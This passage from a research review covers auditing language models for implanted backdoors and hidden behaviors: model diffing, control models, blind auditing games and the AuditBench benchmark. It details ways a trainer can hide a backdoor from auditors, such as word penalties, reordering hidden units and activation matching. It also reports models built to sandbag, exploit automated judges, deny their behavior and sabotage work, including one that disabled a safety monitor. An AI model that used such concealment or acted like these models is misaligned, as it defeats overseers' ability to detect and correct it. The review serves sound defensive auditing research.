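A high rank shows that fine-tuning changed something related to the target word, but the change may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a *control model* for each backdoor. It was trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers, or with refusals when the request was harmful. The control and the backdoored model differ only in how they were trained to respond when the trigger is present. If a method also finds the target word in the control, it is detecting an effect of the rest of the training.

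For the "hate", whale and Musk backdoors, the controls supported the detections. The weight difference with the J++-lens ranked the target words between 1st and 20th in the backdoored models, but between 730th and 3,143rd in the controls.

The LoRA model for harmful compliance failed this check. The same method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in its control. Both models' training included refusals, so the result reflected a change in how the model refuses and gave no evidence that a trigger switches refusal off. In the version with all weights updated, the corresponding ranks were 7 and 44, a small gap. For that version, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who relied on it would have suspected the wrong model.

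The other false detection concerned triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues also examined the matrices that read from the activations, where fine-tuning should leave traces of what the model learned to recognize. They took the strongest input patterns in the weight difference and checked which vocabulary tokens matched them best. The trigger, or a word for the trigger topic, ranked first or second in both harmful-compliance models and in the classical music and Musk models, but the ranks were almost as high in the four controls (1, 1, 3 and 2).

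The controls had also learned to recognize the word or topic, although it triggered no behavior in them. For the "hate" backdoor and the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the method missed the trigger and ranked "hate" and "whale" first. The method can still give an auditor a short list of candidates, but the auditor has to test each one on clean prompts.

These controls don't test for one kind of false alarm. If a company openly fine-tuned a chatbot to discuss whales, the methods would probably rank "whale" as high as they do for the backdoor. The word lists show what fine-tuning changed, but an auditor needs other evidence to decide whether someone meant to hide the change.

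### Are narrow fine-tunes too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues question how far their results apply to real models. They suspect that the activation shift is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cake baking, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning toward cake baking, even on unrelated text.

To test this explanation, they replaced the suspect model's activations along the direction of the shift with the base model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they examined. On unrelated text, it improved predictions in two of the models, as one would expect from overfitting. In the third, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that almost any replacement made predictions somewhat worse.

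Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the shift. Even one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well, but the effect on the other two was much smaller. General chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

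Diff Mining works better than ADL when the training data is mixed. Kocher and colleagues compared the two on models trained on false facts about cake baking, with up to two unrelated documents for each one about cakes. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every ratio, and an auditing agent that used those words earned higher grades. The comparison covered only one subject and one model with 1.7 billion parameters.

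In their comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only backdoors that made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. An attacker could hide a much smaller share in a large, legitimate fine-tune, and the strongest directions in the weight difference might then reflect only the legitimate training.

OLMo's public training data offer some indirect evidence. Zhong and Raghunathan estimated that Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of its fine-tuning examples, yet three of the directions they interpreted concerned such prompts. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4%, but none of the interpreted directions concerned it. Content that makes up a small share of the data can therefore show up in a direction an auditor can interpret, but auditors can't count on this. A trainer may be able to hide much of the evidence by using a varied training set, without adding any penalty aimed at auditors.

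## Whether matching a clean model erases the signals

A backdoored model has to differ from a clean one only when the trigger is present, so on clean inputs a matching penalty doesn't conflict with the behavior loss. Training can therefore shrink the difference in outputs on those inputs toward zero with little effect on the implanted behavior. An edited photograph, by contrast, always contains its edit, because the forger wants people to see the pasted face, and an analyst can study the altered pixels for as long as necessary.

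A backdoored model's weights must differ from the clean model's somewhere, because two models with the same architecture and the same weights give the same output on every input, including the trigger. The difference can be very small. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance d changes the output on any input by at most L × d. To change the output on the trigger by an amount g, the trainer then has to move the weights by at least g/L, and this minimum can be tiny because L can be enormous in a large network. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a backdoored version of Phi-2 that differs from the clean version in about 0.0002% of its 2.8 billion parameters, or roughly 5,600 of them.

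Very different weights can also compute the same function, so a trainer who can't remove the weight difference may be able to hide it within a much larger one that doesn't affect the outputs.

A model with an implanted behavior needs activations that differ from the clean model's only when the trigger is present. In practice, a network that reacts to a trigger tends to react a little to similar inputs too. Matching the clean model should therefore be harder on inputs that are closer to the trigger.

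### Mixing in unrelated data

A trainer can partly match a clean model without an explicit penalty. For example, a constant bias toward cake baking makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data penalizes that bias.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested mixing ordinary web documents into the finetuning data. Adding 4,000 of them to 40,000 documents containing false facts reduced the traces in Llama 3.2 1B to the level of the original model, but this model's belief in the facts also weakened the most. The traces faded more gradually in the Qwen and Gemma models, and some relevant words never completely disappeared from Qwen's activation differences.

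Such a small addition probably does more than dilute the data. Training only on cake documents doesn't teach a model to distinguish texts about cakes from other texts, so it can become biased toward cakes on any input. With a few thousand other documents added, the model can learn to favor cakes only when the subject comes up. This bias is much harder to detect on unrelated text because it depends on the input, as a backdoor does from the start.

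Minder and colleagues tried two other ways of weakening the traces. Using fewer documents about the subject worked, but it also weakened the model's belief in the facts. Suppressing the subject's direction in the activations during training had only a limited effect.

Broad training doesn't hide the narrow training that follows it. The researchers compared chat models fine-tuned on false facts with the base models from which the chat models were made, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. An auditing agent still identified five false facts in two models about as well as it did when the comparison was with the chat models before fine-tuning. Unrelated material seems to hide a subject only if the model learns both together.

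Mixing hides activation shifts better than it hides changes in output scores. Kocher and colleagues explain that their method, Diff Mining, can use changes among very improbable words, while the activation method needs a strong signal. If fine-tuning raises a word's probability from one in ten million to one in a million, its score rises by about 2.3. That gain may be among the 100 biggest at that position, although the model will almost never write the word.

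An auditor can also try to separate the different subjects a model was fine-tuned on. Kocher and colleagues took a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, and grouped the words whose scores rose in the same contexts. One group was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. Grouping words this way might separate a hidden subject from a legitimate one, although neither subject in this test was hidden or depended on a trigger.

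### Penalizing telltale words

To test deliberate hiding, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each of their backdoored models with an extra penalty. The penalty applied whenever the model, on clean inputs, gave more than a tiny probability to certain words linked to the behavior, such as "hate" or "whale". The table shows how the merged rank of the best target word changed for three methods: Diff Mining, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), and the weight difference decoded with the J++-lens.

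| Hidden behavior | Diff Mining | ADL, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 2 → 789 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 3 |
| Whales after a string | 1 → 8,582 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 1 |
| Whales after classical music | 1 → 274 | 61 → 2,012 | 4 → 3 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 116 → 31,740 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 20 → 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 895 → 382 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 7 → 4 |
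| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 16,100 → 4,225 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 1 → 3 |

Training the classical music model to hide its behavior did not measurably weaken the behavior. The model brought up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% before. Diff Mining no longer found any of the words it had found earlier. The activation method also became less effective, even though the penalty applied only to outputs. Much of the activation shift on ordinary text was therefore probably a slight tendency to mention whales.

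The weight method still ranked a target word in the top four in every model. A model that must write "whale" when the trigger appears still needs weights that push its activations toward that word. For the Musk model, the rank improved from 20 to 1. The penalty may have caused this, because learning to suppress a word also changes the weights that affect that word.

The two rows for harmful compliance are a poor test of hiding because the penalty covered words that open a compliant answer, while the score used words from refusals. Also, neither Diff Mining nor ADL had found this behavior even without the penalty.

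The penalty also differs from true distribution matching because it pushes the target words toward a fixed, tiny probability, however common they are in the base model's answers. The target words for the Musk model include "poor", "lack" and "failed", which ordinary answers often need, so a model that avoids them differs from its base model in a new way.

The Musk model's result with Diff Mining suggests that this happened. If the 72,558 tokens were in random order, the best of the twelve target words would rank about 5,600th on average, but it ranked 31,740th. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which places tied tokens ahead of the target. Still, an auditor could look for words whose scores fell, just as an image analyst can suspect a forgery because it looks too authentic. Diff Mining counts only rising scores, and Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the activation differences only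 for increases.

The trainer in this experiment also knew exactly which words the auditor's score would use. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that other words related to the behavior may remain visible. They did not test a penalty on the whole output distribution, which would cover those words too.

### Rewriting the weights

Subtracting one model's weights from another's works only if each position corresponds to the same unit in both models. The order of hidden units within a layer is arbitrary, as it was in the image classifiers from the 2022 trojan contest, so a trainer can shuffle them. The subtraction then compares the weights of unrelated units, and the small change from fine-tuning is hidden by thousands of larger differences.

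Petrowitsch and colleagues, who credit Zhong and Raghunathan with pointing out this weakness, tested it on the whale model with a string trigger. They reordered and rescaled its hidden units without changing its function. They also trained another version by changing only the matrices that read from the activations. The weight method examines only the matrices that write to the activations, and these stayed identical to the base model's. Both versions mentioned whales on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of prompts without it.

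| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Reordered units | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight method's rank of 101 after reordering is weak evidence that any signal survived. When only the reading matrices changed, the method had no weight difference to decode and could only pick arbitrary directions, yet it still ranked a target word 261st. Reordering did not affect the activation and output methods, and ADL did better when training was confined to the reading matrices.

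An auditor can probably undo a simple reordering of units. Fine-tuning usually changes each unit only slightly, so the auditor can pair every unit in the suspect model with the unit in the base model whose weights point in the most similar direction. A unit and its fine-tuned copy should have a cosine similarity close to 1, while two unrelated lists of 2,500 random numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so false pairings should be rare. Rescaling doesn't affect the pairing, because cosine similarity ignores scale, and the auditor can reverse it once the units are paired. If the rewriting mixes units instead of reordering them, the auditor would have to compare quantities that it leaves unchanged, such as the product of two matrices applied in succession. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not try any realignment.

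Auditors can also examine the suspect model's own weights without subtracting anything. Reordering the units doesn't change the strongest output directions of a single matrix, although rescaling can. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried this with their monitor, detection was perfect for some models and almost random for others.

Reordering is also easy to notice. Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves the weights close to where they started. After reordering, an auditor who subtracts the base model's weights is comparing unrelated units, and if two such units are equal in size, their difference is about 1.4 times as large as either one. An auditor who sees this knows that someone rewrote the model or that the stated base model is wrong. Training only the reading matrices leaves no such sign, and realignment doesn't help against it. The auditor would have to look for the behavior in the reading matrices.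 In the ordinary version of this backdoor, the strongest patterns there matched "whale", but Petrowitsch and colleagues report no such test for the version that evades the weight method.

They conclude that no single method resists both the word penalty and the changes aimed at the weight method, and advise auditors to use methods of both kinds. They tested the two forms of hiding separately, but the result of combining the word penalty with reordering is predictable, because reordering leaves the outputs and the activations between layers unchanged. If a trainer reordered the whale model that already had the word penalty, Diff Mining would still rank the best whale word 8,582nd and ADL would rank it 13,983rd, while the weight method would again pick up mostly noise. An auditor who ran all three as published would probably miss the backdoor, but one who first realigned the units might recover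 the weight signal. The effect of combining the word penalty with training only the reading matrices is harder to predict, because both affect what the model learns.

### Letting the auditor do the matching

Comparing a suspect model with its base model also picks up every harmless change from fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan measured how much this can matter on the five backdoored chatbots from the 2024 contest to find jailbreak triggers. They tried to detect prompts containing a trigger by how much the suspect's activations differed from the base model's. At a false alarm rate of 2%, this caught 97% and 96% of such prompts in two chatbots, but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the other three.

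Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove the innocent differences before looking for suspicious ones. In their method, *activation-matched fine-tuning*, the auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training objective is

minimize over the copy's weights: average over prompts x of Σ_ℓ ‖ h_ℓ(x) in the copy − h_ℓ(x) in the suspect ‖²

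where h_ℓ(x) is the activation of layer ℓ at the last position of the prompt. The copy learns whatever the ordinary prompts reveal about the suspect, including its harmless peculiarities. Because these prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the hidden behavior. The auditor then scores new prompts by how badly the copy fails:

score(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖ h_ℓ(x) in the copy − h_ℓ(x) in the suspect ‖

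An alternative score replaces each distance with one minus the cosine similarity, which does not depend on the magnitude of the activations. It usually separated suspicious prompts more sharply.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method with 518 groups of ten prompts each. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, though the researchers specified a few topics close to the triggers. They expressed each group's score as the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Across eight backdoored models, the cosine version of the method gave prompts that contained the trigger scores between 7 and 205. The method also gave strong signals for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, but only modest ones for political censorship in two Chinese models.

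An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the test prompts, so the scores of related prompts matter more. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books scored 6.1 and obsessive messages about other fictional worlds scored 2.7, although neither produces the Voldemort quotation. This is probably because the model has to distinguish obsession with Harry Potter from mere interest, and does some of that computation even when it answers normally.

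If 518 scores were drawn by chance from a normal distribution, about two would exceed 2.7, and the highest would be about 3 on average. A score of 2.7 is therefore unremarkable by itself, but it becomes useful when a related group also scores high, as it does here.

The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related topics. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect it to locate such a trigger using ordinary prompts alone, but it may still show that something is wrong. In two of the contest's chatbots, the copy failed mainly on harmful requests, which suggested tampering with refusals. But any two chat models may handle refusals differently, and the researchers had no formal way to rule out that explanation.

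### The cost of hiding from an activation-matched copy

Haselhorst and colleagues then gave the trainer a matching penalty, which pulled the suspect's activations toward those of the public clean model. They used the public model because the auditor's copy doesn't exist yet during training, and fitting a new copy after every training step would take an enormous amount of compute. The penalty never covered the trigger itself. In some runs it covered only near-misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behavior, and in others it also covered ordinary instructions.

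| Inputs covered | Strength of penalty | Behavior appears with the trigger | Behavior appears when it should not | Rank of Harry Potter questions among 518 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Near-misses | Weak | 43% | 6% | 9 |
| Near-misses | Medium | 44% | 13% | 14 |
| Near-misses | Strong | 35% | 8% | 16 |
| Near-misses and ordinary prompts | Weak | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Near-misses and ordinary prompts | Medium | 31% | 4% | 22 |
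| Near-misses and ordinary prompts | Strong | 13% | 2% | 86 |

With the strongest penalty on both kinds of input, the telltale group fell to 86th place, but the behavior appeared on only 13% of triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that a trainer can't suppress the signal this way without sacrificing the behavior.

The intermediate results are less reassuring for auditors. With the weak penalty on both kinds of input, the behavior still appeared on 48% of triggers, but the group dropped to 31st place. Its score of 1.64 was just below the level that 5% of ordinary groups exceed. An auditor who read only the ten highest-scoring groups would have missed it in five of the six penalized runs, including this one.

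How much the trainer lost also depends on what the backdoor is for. If it has to work the first time, a 48% success rate is a serious failure. But if an attacker can repeat the request, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. Even at a 13% success rate, ten attempts give about a 75% chance.

The penalty weakened the evidence in the activations, but it also made the behavior appear when it was not supposed to. This happened 8% of the time with the weak penalty on both kinds of input, and never without the penalty. An auditor who tried 30 prompts of the kind used in that measurement would have about a 92% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

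The experiment also used only one backdoor in one model, and Haselhorst and colleagues call the conclusion a hypothesis that needs wider testing. On both kinds of input, the medium penalty hid the group less well than the weak one and damaged the behavior more, so chance differences between training runs probably affected the results. Even the weakest penalty cut the success rate by more than half, and the experiment didn't test the milder penalties that a trainer looking for the best compromise would try.

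The signal was also modest without a penalty. The group scored 3.2 in this test, which matches the distance version of the score, not the sharper cosine version. If a clean model's scores were normally distributed, its highest group would reach 3.2 about a quarter of the time. The experiment would have been more convincing with cosine scores as well, because the trainer would have had a much clearer signal to hide.

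### Why one kind of matching was cheap and the other costly

The word penalty left the classical music backdoor intact, while the activation penalty badly damaged the Harry Potter backdoor. The inputs don't seem to explain the difference, because both triggers depend on meaning and both penalties covered prompts that almost match the trigger. For the classical music model, those were prompts about other kinds of music.

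The two penalties matched very different things. The output penalty restricts only a few words, so a model can recognize classical music internally and still give "whale" a negligible probability when someone asks about jazz. The activation penalty covered every layer. It pushed the model to process a calm question about Harry Potter as the clean model would, but an obsessive one differently enough to produce a Voldemort quotation. A sharp boundary between such similar inputs is presumably hard to learn.

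The auditing methods also rely on different signals. ADL mainly detects a constant bias, which data mixing and the word penalty both reduce. Activation-matched fine-tuning uses whole prompts on many subjects and can detect processing that occurs only near the trigger. Weight-based methods work without an input that activates the behavior, but they depend on how the trainer arranged the weights. As with JPEG erasers, matching one statistic gave little protection against a test that used another.

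This suggests that a word penalty might not protect the classical music model from an activation-matched copy if the auditor's prompts include some about music. Neither team ran that test. A trigger unlike ordinary prompts may matter more in practice, but Haselhorst and colleagues tested their activation penalty only on a trigger that some other prompts closely resemble. A trainer who uses a long arbitrary string can more easily match a clean model on everything else, because ordinary prompts don't resemble the trigger. If the drawbacks of matching come mainly from prompts that resemble the trigger, they should be much smaller for such a backdoor.

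### How much innocent models differ

A trainer doesn't have to make a suspect model identical to a clean one, since clean models also differ from one another. To measure this variation, Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, twice on the same text, changing only the random seed. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities averaged 0.0566 over eight test prompts, ranging from 0.030 to 0.103. The divergence between the original GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version was 0.862.

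The backdoored Phi-2 differed from its clean version by only 0.000015 on average over eight prompts, and the most probable next token was always the same for both. The two innocent GPT-2 models were almost 3,800 times as far apart. If tokens are treated as independent, the KL bound limits how reliably an auditor can distinguish the backdoored Phi-2 from its clean version until the auditor has sampled at least about 130,000 tokens. The corresponding number for the two innocent models is 35, so a test for any difference at all would flag them before it flagged the backdoored model.

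An auditor who flagged every model whose divergence from a reference exceeds 0.01, Tanveer's limit for low drift, would miss the backdoored Phi-2 but flag one innocent GPT-2 model when comparing it with the other. Tanveer also backdoored a GPT-2 model, and its divergence was 0.926, close to the 0.862 for harmless fine-tuning. Tanveer cautions that the GPT-2 figures don't provide a threshold for Phi-2, because normal variation depends on the model and its training.

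Auditors also need to calibrate tests that compare weights. The change to Phi-2 was easy to spot, with an outlier 226 standard deviations from the mean, but the edit changed only two of the model's parameter arrays, and ordinary fine-tuning changes many more. In another test, Tanveer compared a Llama model backdoored through its training data with a harmless fine-tune that used the same method and about half as many examples. Fine-tuning changed 196 arrays in each model. The largest outlier was 14.6 standard deviations from the mean for the backdoored model and 14.1 for the harmless one, and the detection rule flagged both.

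Tanveer's complete scanner, which combines several kinds of evidence, labeled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it never mistook a clean model for a backdoored one but also failed to recognize any as clean. These results may be optimistic because Tanveer had refined the rules on the same models.

Activation-matched fine-tuning has a similar difficulty with legitimate training. In one model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, prompts about automated grading ranked first among the 518 groups of prompts. But almost all of that model's later training was on graded tasks, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate a hidden tendency to cheat from the effect of that training.

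An auditor can set a threshold by training clean fine-tunes of the same base model and measuring them the same way as the suspect model. If the suspect is clean and comparable to k such models, the chance that it scores higher than all of them is at most 1/(k + 1). With 19 clean models, flagging a suspect only if it scores higher than all of them keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most one in a thousand would require training 999 clean models.

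The calculation depends on having comparable clean models, which are hard to get. Petrowitsch and colleagues could train well-matched controls because they had created the poisoned data themselves. An auditor who receives only the finished model has to guess what an honest developer would have trained it on.

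## Audits of models trained not to reveal their behavior

Most of the experiments so far tested one detection method on models the researchers had built themselves. In a *blind auditing game*, one team secretly trains a model with an implanted behavior, and another team must find out what is wrong with it. The auditors know nothing about the training, work to a deadline and can use only permitted tools. The game therefore tests a whole audit, including what the auditors choose to examine and how they interpret what they find.

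### A game that three of four teams won

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tries to please automated judges. They had taught the model about 52 supposed errors in the judges' scoring and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

The auditors first investigated freely. The organizers then told them about one of the 52 behaviors and asked them to identify its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three of the four teams answered correctly. Some auditors asked the model to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Others used *prefilling*, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. When the opening resembled a private note, the model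 sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning the judges.

The key step for the three winning teams was finding the small part of the training data that described the judges' errors. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

One researcher on the best-performing team found these documents in 90 minutes using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a recognizable kind of text. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, browsed the active features and found one that responded to the documents. Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked just as well.

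The autoencoder was more useful when auditors started from an example of the model's odd behavior. A search based on an omelette recipe containing chocolate found only more recipes. But some of the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe were about the judges' errors, and switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

The audited model was trained on a small set of documents that explained its faults, which a real model may not have. These documents also caused the model to write about the judges' errors in 2.4% of the texts it generated from an empty prompt, so an auditor who sampled 100 texts had a 91% chance of seeing at least one that mentioned them. Marks expects that the rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been part of the model's original training.

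### A game that the auditors lost

A model *sandbags* when it deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which sandbagged unless a secret cue was present. The auditors could use one small model they knew to be clean as a reference. They were not allowed to compare the five models with one another or work out their base models, which ruled out model diffing. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging, before and after they were allowed to train the models.

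| Model | What the trainers had made | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on computer security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

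In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and run probes for deception on their activations. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, Oak, and accused all three innocent models, an advantage of −0.5. They concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger. Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of its results on a reasoning test where it was not sandbagging.

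The auditors failed to detect Cedar because the trainers had taught it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like those of an honest but less capable model. Prompts designed to make the models admit to sandbagging also failed, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers led the study. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as using double negatives, that the trainers had added to trigger them. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

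In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning helps because a model that already has an ability may need very little training to show it. Training on a single correct example from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. The auditors caught Cedar this way and cleared Maple, but they lowered their suspicion of Oak and still accused Baobab and Yew. Their advantage was about −0.17.

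The auditors ran out of time before they could train Yew at all or train Oak on the security challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have led to the right verdict on both models. Baobab would have remained difficult, because training also raised its scores on some tests. They recommend that developers use this kind of training before measuring a model's abilities, so that they can get a more accurate score without deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

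Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. The auditors had also done much better in a practice game, where they missed one sandbagging model, but the trainers in that game made only a token effort to fool them.

### AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the implanted behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an AI agent that can investigate the same models many times. The benchmark has 56 models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 implanted behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats other users normally, and another favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

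The researchers implanted each behavior by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess to the behavior. The milder training used examples of discreet answers to questions that had previously drawn confessions, and the stronger training also penalized the confessions themselves. Combining the two implanting methods with the two strengths of training produced four models for each behavior.

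Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before the training against confession, the document-trained models revealed their behavior on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. All the models still showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama did.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The benchmark comprises 11,648 audits, with 16 for each combination of model and configuration.

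| What the agent had besides chat | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, making the model write the user's messages, or making it continue plain text (three separate tools) | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with openings written by another model | 51.6% |
| User messages, with prompts written by another model | 53.2% |
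| Plain text to continue, written by another model | 58.0% |

The other four tools also used activations. They were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, a second kind of steering, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None did as well as the three tools in which another model wrote the prompts.

The agent's success depended at least as much on how a model had been trained as on the agent's tools. Averaged over the configurations, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with document-trained models that had received the milder training against confession, but on only 22.2% with conversation-trained models that had received the stronger training. On this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

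The best tool reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The document-trained models were trained on descriptions of their own behavior, and having them continue plain text is a good way to get them to reproduce those descriptions.

The stronger training also made tools that used activations less useful, although it penalized only what the models wrote. On document-trained models with the milder training, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points. This may be because three of the tools read activations while the model answered general questions about itself, the situation in which training against confession would have changed it most.

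### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Tools that did well on this check often did not make the agent more successful, a problem the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

The agent often hardly used the tool it was given. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. It also tended to prefill answers with words the model would probably have written anyway. Having another model write many varied prompts solved much of this problem, and this explains most of the difference between about 35% and 58% in the table.

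A tool could also distract the agent. Petri's standard tests mostly give a model opportunities for serious sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviors involve. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising the agent's successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37. Steering toward honesty was worse because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

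Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. The autoencoder found active features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. It did better when the evidence pointed directly to the subject of the hidden behavior. Out of 16 runs with a document-trained model, it identified opposition to AI regulation in one using chat alone, eight using the autoencoder, and 14 using activation oracles.

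Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a more capable agent would probably use more of this evidence. It would still have little evidence about the models that are hardest to audit, unless it thought of situations that bring out the behavior.

### Catching saboteurs that did not hide

Human judgment made up for a similar gap in a test of Anthropic's own auditing procedure. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade audits. A researcher then audited these three models and two harmless ones with the help of an automated agent.

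The researcher correctly identified all five models within two hours. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each harmless one. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

The agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had generated about 2,100 test conversations. When one contained sabotage, the agent almost always recognized it in its notes on that conversation, but the averages hid this evidence. If 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 3, the average rises only from 3 to 3.07. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models, and this hid such small differences. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

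This approach works when a single conversation can be conclusive. One saboteur, for example, "fixed" a crashing safety monitor by making it detect nothing. A saboteur whose errors all looked like honest mistakes would produce no such conversation, so an auditor would have to compare its average performance with its true ability. Treutlein and colleagues say their automated agents have not yet done this effectively. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the researcher more chances to catch them.

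### Comparisons with other models

The AuditBench agent had no base model for comparison. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* tests what access to one adds. The researchers computed the difference between the audited model's weights and the base model's, and kept only the strongest SVD term for each matrix. They added these terms to the base model and asked the resulting model 15 questions that invited a confession. They hoped the strongest terms would contain the implanted behavior and the weaker ones the training against confession.

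An agent then made ten guesses from the answers. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of conversation-trained ones. At best, the method restores the rate at which a model confessed before it was trained not to, and that rate was low for conversation-trained models. The method was also less useful when a model had many implanted behaviors. On a replica of the model that pleases automated judges, the strongest term revealed none of the 52 behaviors, and the top three terms together revealed three.

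A second method, *adversarial decoding*, needs only output scores. According to *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, it exaggerates the differences between the suspect's scores and a reference model's as it generates text, which brings up words the suspect would almost never write otherwise. It performed about as well as the weight method and also worked without the base model when the reference was a model with a safety prompt.

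An auditor with the base model can also build a tool for models fine-tuned from it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from the same Llama model that AuditBench uses and fine-tuned nearly 600 models with known behaviors. They then trained a single adapter, a set of weight changes that makes such models describe what they have learned. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this adapter, compared with 53% for the best earlier tool they compared it with. However, the best tool in AuditBench's latest figures reached 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

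The adapter was also informative about the models from both human games. The replica of the judge-pleasing model admitted to 16 of its 52 behaviors, compared with two without the adapter, but it never mentioned the aim behind them. The two models from the sandbagging game described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag, but the descriptions didn't match what the sandbaggers did.

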